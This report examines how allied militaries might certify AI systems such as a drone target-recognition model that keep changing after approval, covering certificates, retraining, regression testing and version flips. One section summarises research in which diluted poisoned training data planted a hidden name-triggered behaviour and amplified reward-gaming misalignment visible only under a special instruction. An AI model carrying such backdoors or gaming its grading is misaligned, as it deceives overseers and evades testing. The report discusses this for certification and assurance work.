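# Can allied militaries jointly certify AI systems that keep changing?

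## What a military certificate asserts and who issues it

Military certification is a responsible authority's formal statement that a defined system meets defined requirements for a defined use. Armed forces certify aircraft, weapons and software this way, and the practice developed around equipment that rarely changes after passing its tests. AI systems built with machine learning fit this practice poorly, because they learn their behaviour from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and their developers expect to keep changing them after delivery. The problem is greater among allies, because several countries may use the same system, each answers to its own authority, and some may alter their own copy.

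An American company builds the MQ-9B, a large remotely piloted aircraft, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) flies a version called Protector, which has a British certificate. Suppose the British add a target-recognition model, a program that takes in the aircraft's video and labels each vehicle as a tank, a truck or something else. Suppose also that an Estonian artillery battery, which owns neither the aircraft nor the program, receives those labels and must decide how far to trust them.

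### From verification to operational approval

Verification and validation are different checks. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, defines verification as determining that a model matches its developer's description and specifications, and validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Suppose the specification requires the recognition model to find nine out of ten tanks in daylight from a stated height. Verification establishes whether it does. If the people who wrote the specification assumed summer conditions and the RAF flies over snow, the model can pass verification and still be no help to the crew or the Estonians, a problem that only validation would reveal.

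Test and evaluation (T&E) means measuring what a system does and judging whether that is good enough for its use. Verification and validation both draw on it. The National Academies' 2023 report for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, describes the two phases into which the US Air Force has traditionally split this work. In developmental T&E, engineers check technical specifications and safety of flight. In operational T&E, representative crews try to carry out a mission in conditions as close to combat as possible. Systems that pass the operational phase are cleared for fielding, and the rest return to the developmental phase. The report argues that this sequence worked well for most weapons for seventy years but fails for AI, whose models need retraining as conditions change.

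Qualification is the testing and analysis that show a design meets its requirements, and certification is the statement an authority makes based on that evidence. The European Defence Agency's *EMAR 21* (2025), a model rulebook for military airworthiness that European states write into their own regulations, defines certification as recognising that a product complies with the applicable airworthiness requirements and then declaring that it does. A further step, operational approval, permits units to use the system on real missions.

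The Protector drone passed these points at different times for different purposes. The UK's Military Aviation Authority certified it on 29 April 2025, before it entered service (Jennings, *Protector receives Military Type Certification ahead of entry into UK service*, 2025). An RAF test squadron led the test and evaluation before its entry into service (Royal Air Force, 2025). By January 2026 the drone had deployed on operations, but the defence minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament in *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026) that it had not reached initial operating capability, the milestone at which an ordinary unit can use a system effectively.

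Weapons took longer. The manufacturer finished qualification tests for the Paveway IV guided bomb and the Brimstone 3 missile on 18 June 2026, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Completes Qualification Testing for UK Protector Weapons* (2026). Those tests did not clear the missile for use. George Allison of the *UK Defence Journal* later reported the minister's answer that officials still had to analyse the Brimstone trial data before issuing "operational clearances", while Paveway IV had been available for operations since March.

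None of this would help the Estonian battery much. The type certificate covers whether the aircraft is safe to fly, and the weapons tests cover whether a missile leaves it cleanly. Somebody would have to certify separately that the recognition model can tell a tank from a tractor.

### The form of a certificate

Under the legal wording, a certificate is a statement by authority X that configuration C meets requirements R for use U, based on evidence E. A configuration is the exact recorded state of a system, including its software version.

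All five appear in EMAR 21. A company that wants a type certificate, which approves a design rather than a single aircraft, must describe every configuration it wants the certificate to cover. It must also name the intended use and propose which requirements will apply and how it will show that the design meets them. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 5810*, the British certificate likewise means that the design has passed a systematic, independent check against airworthiness requirements.

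American documents differ more in wording than in form. A US Air Force flight authorization records the configuration, its limits and its intended usage. It also lists the risks that a responsible official has accepted, which the five-part form leaves implicit. The US Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR (2016), likewise assesses the airworthiness of a particular configuration within approved usage limits.

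The table shows the form filled in twice. The middle column follows General Atomics' *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025), and the right-hand column is a guess at what a certificate for the recognition model might contain.

| Part | Protector's type certificate | The recognition model |
|---|---|---|
| X, the authority | UK Military Aviation Authority | The responsible authority in each country that uses it |
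| C, the configuration | The design of the Protector RG Mk1 | One version of the model, with its code, camera, computer and settings |
| R, the requirements | STANAG 4671, NATO's airworthiness standard for drones | A minimum share of tanks found and a ceiling on false alarms |
| U, the use | Flight without geographic restrictions, including over populous areas | Spotting armoured vehicles by day over northern Europe, with an analyst checking |
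| E, the evidence | More than 140,000 pages of technical data | Results on video that the developers kept out of training |

The evidence for Protector was slow and expensive to produce. General Atomics says developing an aircraft that could meet the standard took eleven years and more than $500 million. The work included three flight-test aircraft and a fatigue test that put a full-scale airframe through the equivalent of 120,000 flight hours.

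### What C is when the system learns

The recognition model would almost certainly be a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. The model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit responds to its inputs. During training, a computer runs labelled images through the network, compares the output with the correct label, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many times. After training stops, the crew can run the model on new video without changing its weights. A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same from one approval until the next approved update.

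Developers can change the weights later in several ways. Retraining produces new weights from new or enlarged data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set, perhaps a few thousand pictures of a vehicle that has just appeared at the front. Online learning changes the model during operational use, so it may be different at the end of a sortie than at take-off. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) calls online learning "particularly vexing for testing", because testers never have a settled system to test.

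A drone's model is worth retraining because no training set covers everything the drone will meet, and conditions drift away from those the set did cover. The National Academies therefore treat retraining as routine upkeep that should continue for as long as the model is in service. Each round produces a newer version, which somebody has to evaluate and redeploy.

Certifiers cannot tell how retraining has changed a model's behaviour by inspecting its weights. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of these adjustable numbers, and the Department of Defense notes that they generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. The drawing of a redesigned bracket shows which part differs, but retraining may shift every weight slightly, and comparing the old and new files does not show whether the model has got worse at recognising trucks. EASA, the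 European Union's civil aviation regulator, lists sensitivity to model updates among the ways such systems can differ from conventional software.

### Where the form assumes that C stays fixed

Under EMAR 21, a type design defines a product's configuration. It consists of a list of drawings and specifications, together with materials, manufacturing methods and limitations, and must carry its own identification. A file of model weights can also be identified precisely, but that identification goes out of date much sooner if the system keeps changing.

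Test evidence depends on the same assumption. Before each compliance test, the applicant has to confirm that the test article conforms to the proposed design. If the authority will witness or run the test, the applicant may not make any change afterwards that would undermine that confirmation. Likewise, a fatigue test on one airframe is informative about the sixteen aircraft that Britain ordered because they share its structure. Test results for January's recognition model are informative about June's model only if something more than a shared file name connects the two.

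The authority sets requirements for a particular design, so a company that wants to make a major change has to propose the applicable requirements again along with it. Learned systems also complicate the usual way of verifying requirements, in which engineers break a broad requirement into small ones and check the software against each. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) identifies these low-level requirements and their verification as the area where AI differs most from traditional software.

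The approved use rests on the limits of one design. At the end of the process, the applicant declares that it has identified no feature that might make the product unsafe for the uses it has applied for. The conditions in which a learned model performs well depend heavily on its training data. Retraining on Baltic winter footage might improve the model over snow and make it worse over dry fields, but the certificate would still describe the approved use in the same words.

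The timing of the authority's reviews also assumes a stable design, which is reasonable for an aircraft because its design does not change by itself. Under the European Defence Agency's rules, a type certificate has unlimited duration, though the authority can revoke it. The holder must report unsafe conditions, normally within 72 hours. Otherwise, the authority reviews the design again mainly when someone applies to change it. An application can stay open for five years.

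British advice on AI makes the same assumption. For early uses, the Military Aviation Authority recommends models that "remain fixed" after training and operate only within defined conditions. It says systems that adjust their own behaviour in real time would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them. The notice covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features, so a model that only labels video might fall outside it. Still, it is a fair guide to how an airworthiness regulator thinks about the problem.

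### National signatures and three kinds of joint certificate

National authorities sign military certificates. Protector's certification requirements came from NATO, but a British authority signed the certificate. NATO's *Standardization* (2022) defines a STANAG, or standardization agreement, as a document in which NATO members agree to implement a common standard, in whole or in part and with or without reservations. Each member decides whether to ratify and implement it.

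Under the recognition model, a system could need more than one approval at home before any ally became involved. The Department of Defense, for example, lists separate certifications for safety, cybersecurity and the ability to work with other forces' systems, along with approvals that depend on the platform or mission, such as airworthiness or the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons. Different authorities administer them.

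"Joint certification" can mean three things. The most demanding is a shared certificate, in which all the participating authorities sign the same statement about the same configuration, requirements and use. EMAR 21 leaves room for this by defining "the authority" in a multinational programme as the airworthiness authorities of the participating nations. No supranational body signs for them. They must all agree at the start, and presumably again whenever the configuration changes.

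Allies can also issue parallel certificates, in which each authority signs its own statement based on shared evidence. This avoids repeating tests and leaves each country free to set its own requirements and decide how the system may be used. Britain might approve the recognition model for cueing a camera operator, while Estonia might look at the same results and decline to approve it for aiming guns. An agreement among MQ-9B users could support this. The Royal Air Force's *Belgium and the UK sign the MQ-9B International Cooperation Programme MOU* reports that the two countries have agreed to cooperate on certification and airworthiness, among other things, with six more nations as observers.

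The third possibility is recognition, in which one nation certifies and the others accept its certificate within their own systems, though in practice they still check the work behind it. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA Recognition* describes a process, either one-way or mutual, that evaluates a foreign regulator through a long set of questions about its functions and its rules on inspection, production and certification. Even after a favourable result, British officials cannot use the foreign regulator's work "without further analysis", and a British team must assess that work and deal with any differences that present a risk. The same process is the basis for recognition among the air forces of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and within NATO.

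Recognition also applies only to what the original certificate covered. If Britain had certified the recognition model for use with an analyst checking each label, the Estonian battery could not treat that certificate as approval to fire based on the labels alone.

All three arrangements need a configuration that everyone can identify. If the British retrain the recognition model every month, then by February a certificate signed in January describes a file that no aircraft is running. The Department of Defense expects the same problem with accreditation, its term for the official finding that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose, because frequent retraining means someone has to judge which revised models need validating again. If C changes every month, either the certificate lapses every month or the authority is certifying something other than C.

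## How a learning system changes after it has been approved

Monthly retraining produces a new, dated model file, but some changes alter what a system does without changing the file, and others alter the file without anyone outside one squadron knowing. Six kinds of change matter for certification. They leave different records, are visible to different people, and happen at very different speeds.

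### Six kinds of change

A model can become less accurate after approval even if it never changes, because the conditions it works in do. Suppose the British approve the recognition model in June. By January, snow covers the fields and the enemy has welded metal cages over its tanks. The weights are still the ones the authority tested, but the program may now label some of those tanks as trucks or sheds. Inspecting the file wouldn't reveal these errors, so somebody has to compare the labels with what the vehicles turned out to be. In a war, that information comes late, if at all. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect such "data drift" after deployment.

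Scheduled retraining is the usual answer to drift. The developer collects new footage, pays people to label it, trains new weights and sends them to the squadron, perhaps once a month. Engineers do the training on large computers, then convert the result to run on the small processor in the aircraft. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* warns that differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies. The paper, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, also describes the record EASA wants, which traces each version from the raw data through the training runs to the model on board. The developer holds that record, so an ally sees it only if an agreement provides for it.

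Fine-tuning on local data is quicker and harder to track. Suppose an RAF detachment in Estonia photographs a new rocket launcher and spends a weekend training the model on two thousand pictures of it. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights that work alongside them. An inspector who checked only the file of original weights would find the approved version. The manufacturer and the Belgians who fly the same type of aircraft might not know about the additional weights.

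A supplier can also replace the underlying model. Suppose the Estonian battery's brigade headquarters summarises each day's drone sightings with a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and draft documents. When the model's maker releases a successor, the brigade receives a different network trained on different data. The brigade can record the version name and date, but if the company keeps the model closed, it cannot examine the weights or the training data. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company could change it without changing the version name. The Pentagon plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on its classified and unclassified networks, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

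The brigade could also change its assistant without changing the model. A language model responds to a prompt, which usually begins with standing instructions that ordinary users never see. It may also use tools, such as a map database, and consult reference documents. If a staff officer edits the instructions to exclude unconfirmed sightings from summaries, the assistant could omit a tank column that it would previously have put at the top. Vision systems also have settings that affect what they report. Suppose the recognition model reports a tank whenever its confidence score passes 60 per cent. If someone raises that threshold to 80, the crew will get fewer false alarms but miss more real tanks, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

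Online learning leaves the least to inspect. Suppose two drones carry receivers that learn to recognise unfamiliar radar signals during a sortie. They take off with identical models, but because they encounter different radars, their models differ by the time they land. Unless the aircraft stored the intermediate versions, nobody can later tell which one was running when a receiver missed an air-defence radar. Australia, Britain and the United States have already come fairly close to this by retraining models in flight during a trial under AUKUS, their defence pact.

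The table lists the records, visibility and pace of each kind of change. The intervals are estimates for systems like those in these examples.

| Change | What a record can show | Who can see it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift around a frozen model | Nothing in the configuration; falling accuracy, if someone checks old labels against later evidence | Crews and analysts, once errors accumulate | All the time, with jumps when the season, theatre or enemy equipment changes |
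| Scheduled retraining | New weights, data, training code and test results | The developer and the authority it reports to | Monthly to yearly |
| Fine-tuning on local data | An add-on file and the local pictures, if the unit keeps them | The unit that did it | Within days or weeks of something new appearing |
| Replacement by the supplier | A version name, a date and whatever the supplier publishes | The supplier; customers see mainly the outputs | Every few months |
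| New prompts, tools or reference data | An edit history, if the system keeps one | Local administrators | Daily, or continuously for live data |
| Online learning | On-board logs, if the aircraft stores them | Usually nobody until after landing | Seconds to minutes |

Local fine-tuning and edited instructions would probably cause allies the most trouble. A junior officer can do either in a few days or less, and neither produces a document that people would think to send to Tallinn.

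### The American thirty-day rule

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wants to use suppliers' newest commercial AI models within thirty days of their public release. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, signed an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January ordering its Chief Digital and AI Office to agree delivery schedules with suppliers that make this possible (Department of War, 2026). He also made it a primary criterion for buying models in future. He argues that commercial models are improving too fast for the department to work with ones that are months or years old.

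The rule covers models that companies release to the public and also sell to the department, chiefly the large general-purpose ones. It most clearly applies to GenAI.mil, a service meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to such models at all classification levels. Another of the memorandum's seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. If one of those agents runs on a vendor's public model, the thirty-day rule apparently applies to it too. The unclassified text contains no exception for weapons or safety-critical systems.

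The rule does not cover the recognition model, because the thirty days start when a model is released to the public, and nobody releases military target-recognition models. Nor does it cover other models that defence companies or government laboratories train privately, local fine-tuning, or edits to prompts. The criterion applies to future purchases, not existing contracts. It concerns the ability to deploy quickly, and Hegseth did not order every unit to switch models by the thirtieth day. The rule does not bind allies, although a British or Estonian officer working in an American headquarters would presumably use whatever model the Americans had installed.

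Under a separate, broader order in the memorandum, managers who buy AI capabilities must insist on modular designs that let the department replace components "at commercial velocity". Those components could include a recognition model, but the order sets no fixed number of days for replacing them. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for defence contractors, discusses the thirty-day target alongside Hegseth's demand for monthly reports on how fast the leading projects deploy their systems.

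In the memorandum, Hegseth treats certification mainly as an obstacle. He lists it, along with test and evaluation, among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they inhibit rapid fielding, and he creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". There is a reasonable case for haste, because a new model may be better and safer than the one it replaces, and an authority that needs a year to approve each version would then keep soldiers on inferior software. But the thirty days start at public release, when the department's testers may never have seen the model before. Integration, national testing and any allied review would all have to fit into those thirty days.

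### Learned and learning systems

A distinction from civil aviation helps with part of the problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, calls a system "learned" if it stays fixed in the operating environment and "learning" if it keeps changing there. The agency avoids the more common "offline" and "online" learning because readers might think they refer to an internet connection. Even a very large neural network can be part of a learned system if training stopped before the system went into use.

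Engineers test the version of a learned system that will fly. The company may record data in service and train a successor, but every new version needs its own safety assurance, and the time this takes limits how often the company can update. With a learning system, nobody can qualify each version, so the FAA concludes that the evidence has to cover the learning process itself. It mentions active monitoring and recurrent certification as possible remedies, which may require new regulations. The FAA ranks this work as a lower priority than work on learned systems, and in 2024 it expected learning systems to remain at the research stage for more than three years.

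Learned systems are entering aviation slowly. The FAA scheduled its first position papers on particular uses of machine learning for early 2026 and set no date for formal advisory circulars. In the meantime, it handles applications one by one. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose this function for the trial because the pilot can ignore the advice, so little depends on it.

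EASA has set a similar limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, in which each example comes with the correct answer. It will also exclude the two most safety-critical of aviation's five levels. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal, still to come, will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

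In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the agency's guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent. Neither requires a system to keep learning in service. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good outcomes, and a developer can do all of it in a simulator and then freeze the weights. A drone can likewise fly without human supervision on a model that never changes.

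Industry is writing a standard with the same limit. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that develop technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to an FAA meeting, explains that the first issue would cover only "non-adaptive" models trained by supervised learning, up to the middle of the five levels of criticality. The committee ruled out online learning to limit risk. Under the draft, a deployed model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, with no status in between for a model that is still improving.

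That standard is late. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE once planned to publish the standard at the end of 2025, and the committee later moved the date to June 2026. In late October 2026, the page for EUROCAE's AI working group, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would add is due in June 2027.

Under the regulators' distinction, only one of the six kinds of change, online learning, turns a learned system into a learning one. A model that its developer retrains every Friday still counts as a learned system, and so does a commercial model that the Pentagon replaces within thirty days of each release. The FAA handles drift through its programme for continued operational safety, as it would if a conventional aircraft met conditions its designers had not considered. A frozen language model with reference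 documents that change every hour is harder to classify, because its answers change while its weights stay the same. Freezing a model for the length of a mission gives an authority something definite to test, but the next version could still behave quite differently.

### What a small update can break

Small updates to a neural network often have large or unpredictable effects, because the same weights serve many purposes, so approving a new version takes more than paperwork. Training adjusts whichever weights reduce the errors on the new examples, and by default nothing protects abilities that those examples do not exercise. In the extreme case, known as catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an old ability while it learns a new one. If the RAF fine-tuned its model only on two thousand pictures of the rocket launcher, the model might become excellent at identifying launchers but noticeably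 worse at identifying tanks. Developers commonly mix old examples with the new ones to reduce this effect.

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning on harmless material can unintentionally weaken those refusals. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make a model misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned on every prompt. Harmless training data can have broad effects too. In earlier work that this study extends, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 bird names that went out of use after the nineteenth century, and the model adopted a broad nineteenth-century persona.

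Clarke and colleagues' main finding is that diluting "poisoned" examples with clean examples of the same kind made their effect on a model much stronger, although one would expect dilution to weaken the effect or at least do no harm. The poisoned examples came from a source with some unwanted trait but were too weak to teach a model that trait by themselves.

In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to respond only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on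 only the original lists for the same number of steps had no such effect, so the additional training steps alone were not the cause.

Their tentative explanation is statistical. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a number sequence always occur together, so the model cannot learn from them which one goes with German. Training links the trait mostly to the task, which has no visible effect in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which rules out the task, so the trait becomes linked to the name instead.

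In a more worrying version, the training examples showed a model gaming the way its work was graded, under a special instruction that asked it to do so. After training on those examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time under the special instruction. When only a fifth of the training set was such examples and the rest were clean, the rate reached 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, the rate was 4.5 per cent, about the same as before this training. Testers who used only the ordinary instruction would have missed the increase.

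A certifying authority cannot always clear training data one batch at a time, because a batch may be harmless in one training set and harmful in another. If Britain, Belgium and Estonia each checked their own footage, found no problems and then pooled it, the combined set could still be harmful.

### From language models to cameras

Much of this evidence does not apply directly to a model that labels vehicles, because such a model has no persona and does not refuse requests. Training can still cause problems, however, because the model's weights are shared and it can learn to rely on any feature that happens to correlate with a label.

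Clarke and colleagues also tested the effect of dilution on images. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on a set that included 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label, 7. The network then read 9.8 per cent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as sevens, although these digits had never carried a wrong label in training. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. Without the patch, the network misread at most 0.3 per cent of the test digits as sevens. Adding the same number of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure for patched digits from 9.8 to 6.2 per cent, so the effect depended on which clean digits were added.

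An accident could conceivably produce the same pattern in military footage. Suppose one squadron's camera has a scratched lens, and an inexperienced team labels some of the tanks in its video as trucks. If the developer mixes that video with correctly labelled footage from other squadrons, the model might learn to associate the scratch with trucks. Tests on footage from undamaged cameras would not reveal this. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source before mixing data, but have not tested whether this works.

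Their percentages do not predict how a real military system would behave. Handwritten digits are far simpler than aerial video, and the researchers planted the wrong labels on purpose. Their language experiments used two small models, almost always with LoRA, and did not test full fine-tuning on anything larger. It is still unknown how often a target-recognition model in operational use would acquire this kind of fault.

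It is safer to predict that perception models will forget some of what they have learned. This can happen even with correct labels and an undamaged lens, if the examples in an update don't cover everything the previous version could do. After the model had trained on rocket launchers for a weekend, the British would have to test it again on tanks, trucks and empty fields. The smaller the drop in performance they wanted to detect, the more tests they would need.

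## What tests of one version prove about the next

The number of tests a new version needs depends mostly on how rare its failures have to be. One serious failure would be for the recognition model to label a civilian bus as a tank and for that label to reach the Estonian battery. Each separate occasion on which the drone films a bus counts as one trial. The best possible result for the British authority is a long run of trials with no failures, which is also the easiest case to calculate.

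### How many clean trials a claim needs

If the model mislabels a bus with probability p, it gets n buses in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that only just breaches the authority's limit could therefore pass by luck. The authority decides how large a chance of that it will accept, α, and picks n so that (1 − p)ⁿ is no larger than α. Taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free trials, rounded up:

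n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the model mislabels fewer than 1 bus in 100, testers need 299 trials without an error. They get this number by dividing ln(0.05) by ln(0.99), which gives 298.1, and rounding up. The 0.05 is one minus the confidence level. For fewer than 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995 trials. A quick approximation is to divide three by the error rate, which gives 300 and 3,000.

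A model fails the 299-trial test if it mislabels a single bus, and a plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 trials. A model that mislabels 1 bus in 10,000, a tenth of the error rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, still has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one mistake in 2,995 trials and failing the test.

The table shows the yearly burden if every monthly update resets the count to zero.

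| Limit on p | Clean trials per version | Twelve versions, 95% confidence in each | Twelve versions, 95% confidence in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3,588 | 6,552 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 35,940 | 65,736 |

The numbers in the last column are larger because the 5 per cent risk recurs with each version. If all twelve models were exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one would pass would be 46 per cent. To keep the risk at 5 per cent for the whole year, the authority has to divide α by twelve. A tester would also have to run about a hundred trials a day to complete 2,995 trials of a commercial model within the Pentagon's thirty days.

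The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, with the same chance of failure each time, and that the test inputs are statistically representative of operational use. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues set out these assumptions for software in general in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020). Aerial video easily violates both. Three hundred frames of one bus amount to little more than one trial, and fifty buses filmed on the same sunny afternoon share their light and camera angle. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives cautious limits without the first assumption, but that kind of correction can't make footage from an English summer representative of an Estonian winter.

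### The same average with different mistakes

Most requirements for a recognition model tolerate some errors, as in the specification of nine tanks out of ten. Testers then compare average accuracy, which can hide many differences between versions, even if they show the June and July versions the same 1,000 vehicles.

| | July right | July wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **June right** | 870 | 30 |
| **June wrong** | 30 | 70 |

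The June and July models are each right 900 times, but July's fails on 30 vehicles that June's got right. If most of those are tanks under camouflage nets, a crew that has learned to rely on the program to identify such tanks is worse off than before.

Researchers call such a case a negative flip, and they measure the rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides the flips by all the cases, which gives 3 per cent here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them only by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 3.3 per cent. For a given number of flips, the gap between the two rates is wider when the old version was less accurate.

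The published evidence closest to the drone's model comes from image classifiers. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one network that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of a standard set of photographs, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the set. If the first copy was right and the second wrong in half of those cases, replacing the first with the second would have a negative flip rate of 5.2 per cent with no change in accuracy. So a developer who retrains from scratch on the same data should expect new mistakes, even if only the random numbers change.

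Language models' answers also flip between versions, sometimes far more often. Sheng and Lu ran successive releases of small open models on the same questions, and the table gives four of their results.

| Update | Task | Change in accuracy | Old correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple-choice exam | −0.6 points | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Multiple-choice exam | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
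| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Short programs | +9.4 points | 17 of 121 (14.0%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |

The exam figures probably overstate the problem. Llama 3 answered without working through the questions and got fewer than a third of them right. Some of its 951 correct answers must therefore have been lucky guesses, on questions the next version could easily get wrong. The flips on the exam were concentrated among answers in which the old model had low confidence, though this pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming.

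Newer commercial models show the same spread. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well a passage answers a search query, a task similar to deciding which drone sightings belong in a brigade's summary. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. Moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash produced negative flips (cases the older model graded correctly and the newer one did not) at a rate of 2.3 per cent, while moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini produced them at 28.0 per cent. The paper describes these figures as shares of the older model's correct grades, but they fit its accuracy figures only as shares of all cases. If they are shares of all cases, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right. The result also depended on the instructions, as the same GPT update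 had a flip rate of 11.5 per cent with a more structured grading scheme.

Developers can train a new model to produce fewer flips. Yan and colleagues penalised the new network during training for departing from the old one, especially on images the old one had classified correctly. The flip rate fell from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Predicting flips in service seems harder. Sheng and Lu tested warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, but none worked across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model, which gave a clear net gain in one of three trials.

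An updated model may still recognise an ordinary tank but miss one that an adversary has disguised, even though the old version recognised both. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this a robustness negative flip. Tests on undisguised vehicles would not detect it.

### Testing old and new on the same footage

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that worked before. If both versions are tested on the same footage, a difference in their scores can't come from one version getting a harder sample of vehicles. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the resulting gain in precision as "free", provided the two models tend to fail on the same cases, as most do.

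The result of such a paired test depends only on the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that the remaining cases give no information about which version is better. In the June and July table, testers would compare the 30 losses with the 30 gains and find no difference in overall accuracy.

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of paired cases:

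n ≥ (z_α√ψ + z_β√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

Here ψ is the share of cases in which exactly one version is right, and δ is the true difference in accuracy. The two z values, which set the risks of error, are 1.645 and 0.842 for a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real drop. If accuracy has fallen from 90 to 88 per cent and exactly one version is right on 10 per cent of vehicles, the testers need about 1,540 vehicles, using the same vehicles for both versions. With separate samples they would need about 3,020 for each version, or 6,050 in all.

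That saving is typical. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many cases as the paired test. The paired test also saves labour, because when both versions give a vehicle the same label, they are both right or both wrong, and nobody has to establish what the vehicle was. An analyst could check the couple of hundred vehicles on which the versions disagree instead of all 1,540.

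Small drops still take many cases to detect. With the same 10 per cent disagreement, detecting a one-point fall takes about 6,200 paired cases. Test sets are often too small to detect such differences. In a worked example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), 500 paired cases had only about a 25 per cent chance of revealing a real difference, and 2,000 had a nearly 80 per cent chance.

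### What earlier evidence can carry over

Some evidence remains valid after an update because it concerns things the update doesn't change. Retraining an aircraft's AI does not weaken its wing, and testers can reuse their scenarios and the labels on their footage. Evidence about the model's behaviour is harder to reuse. The Department of Defense warns that rapid configuration changes make it still harder for test teams to generalise from individual AI tests. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article in a military testing journal, proposes combining results from simulations, recorded data and live trials, since no single phase of testing yields enough evidence.

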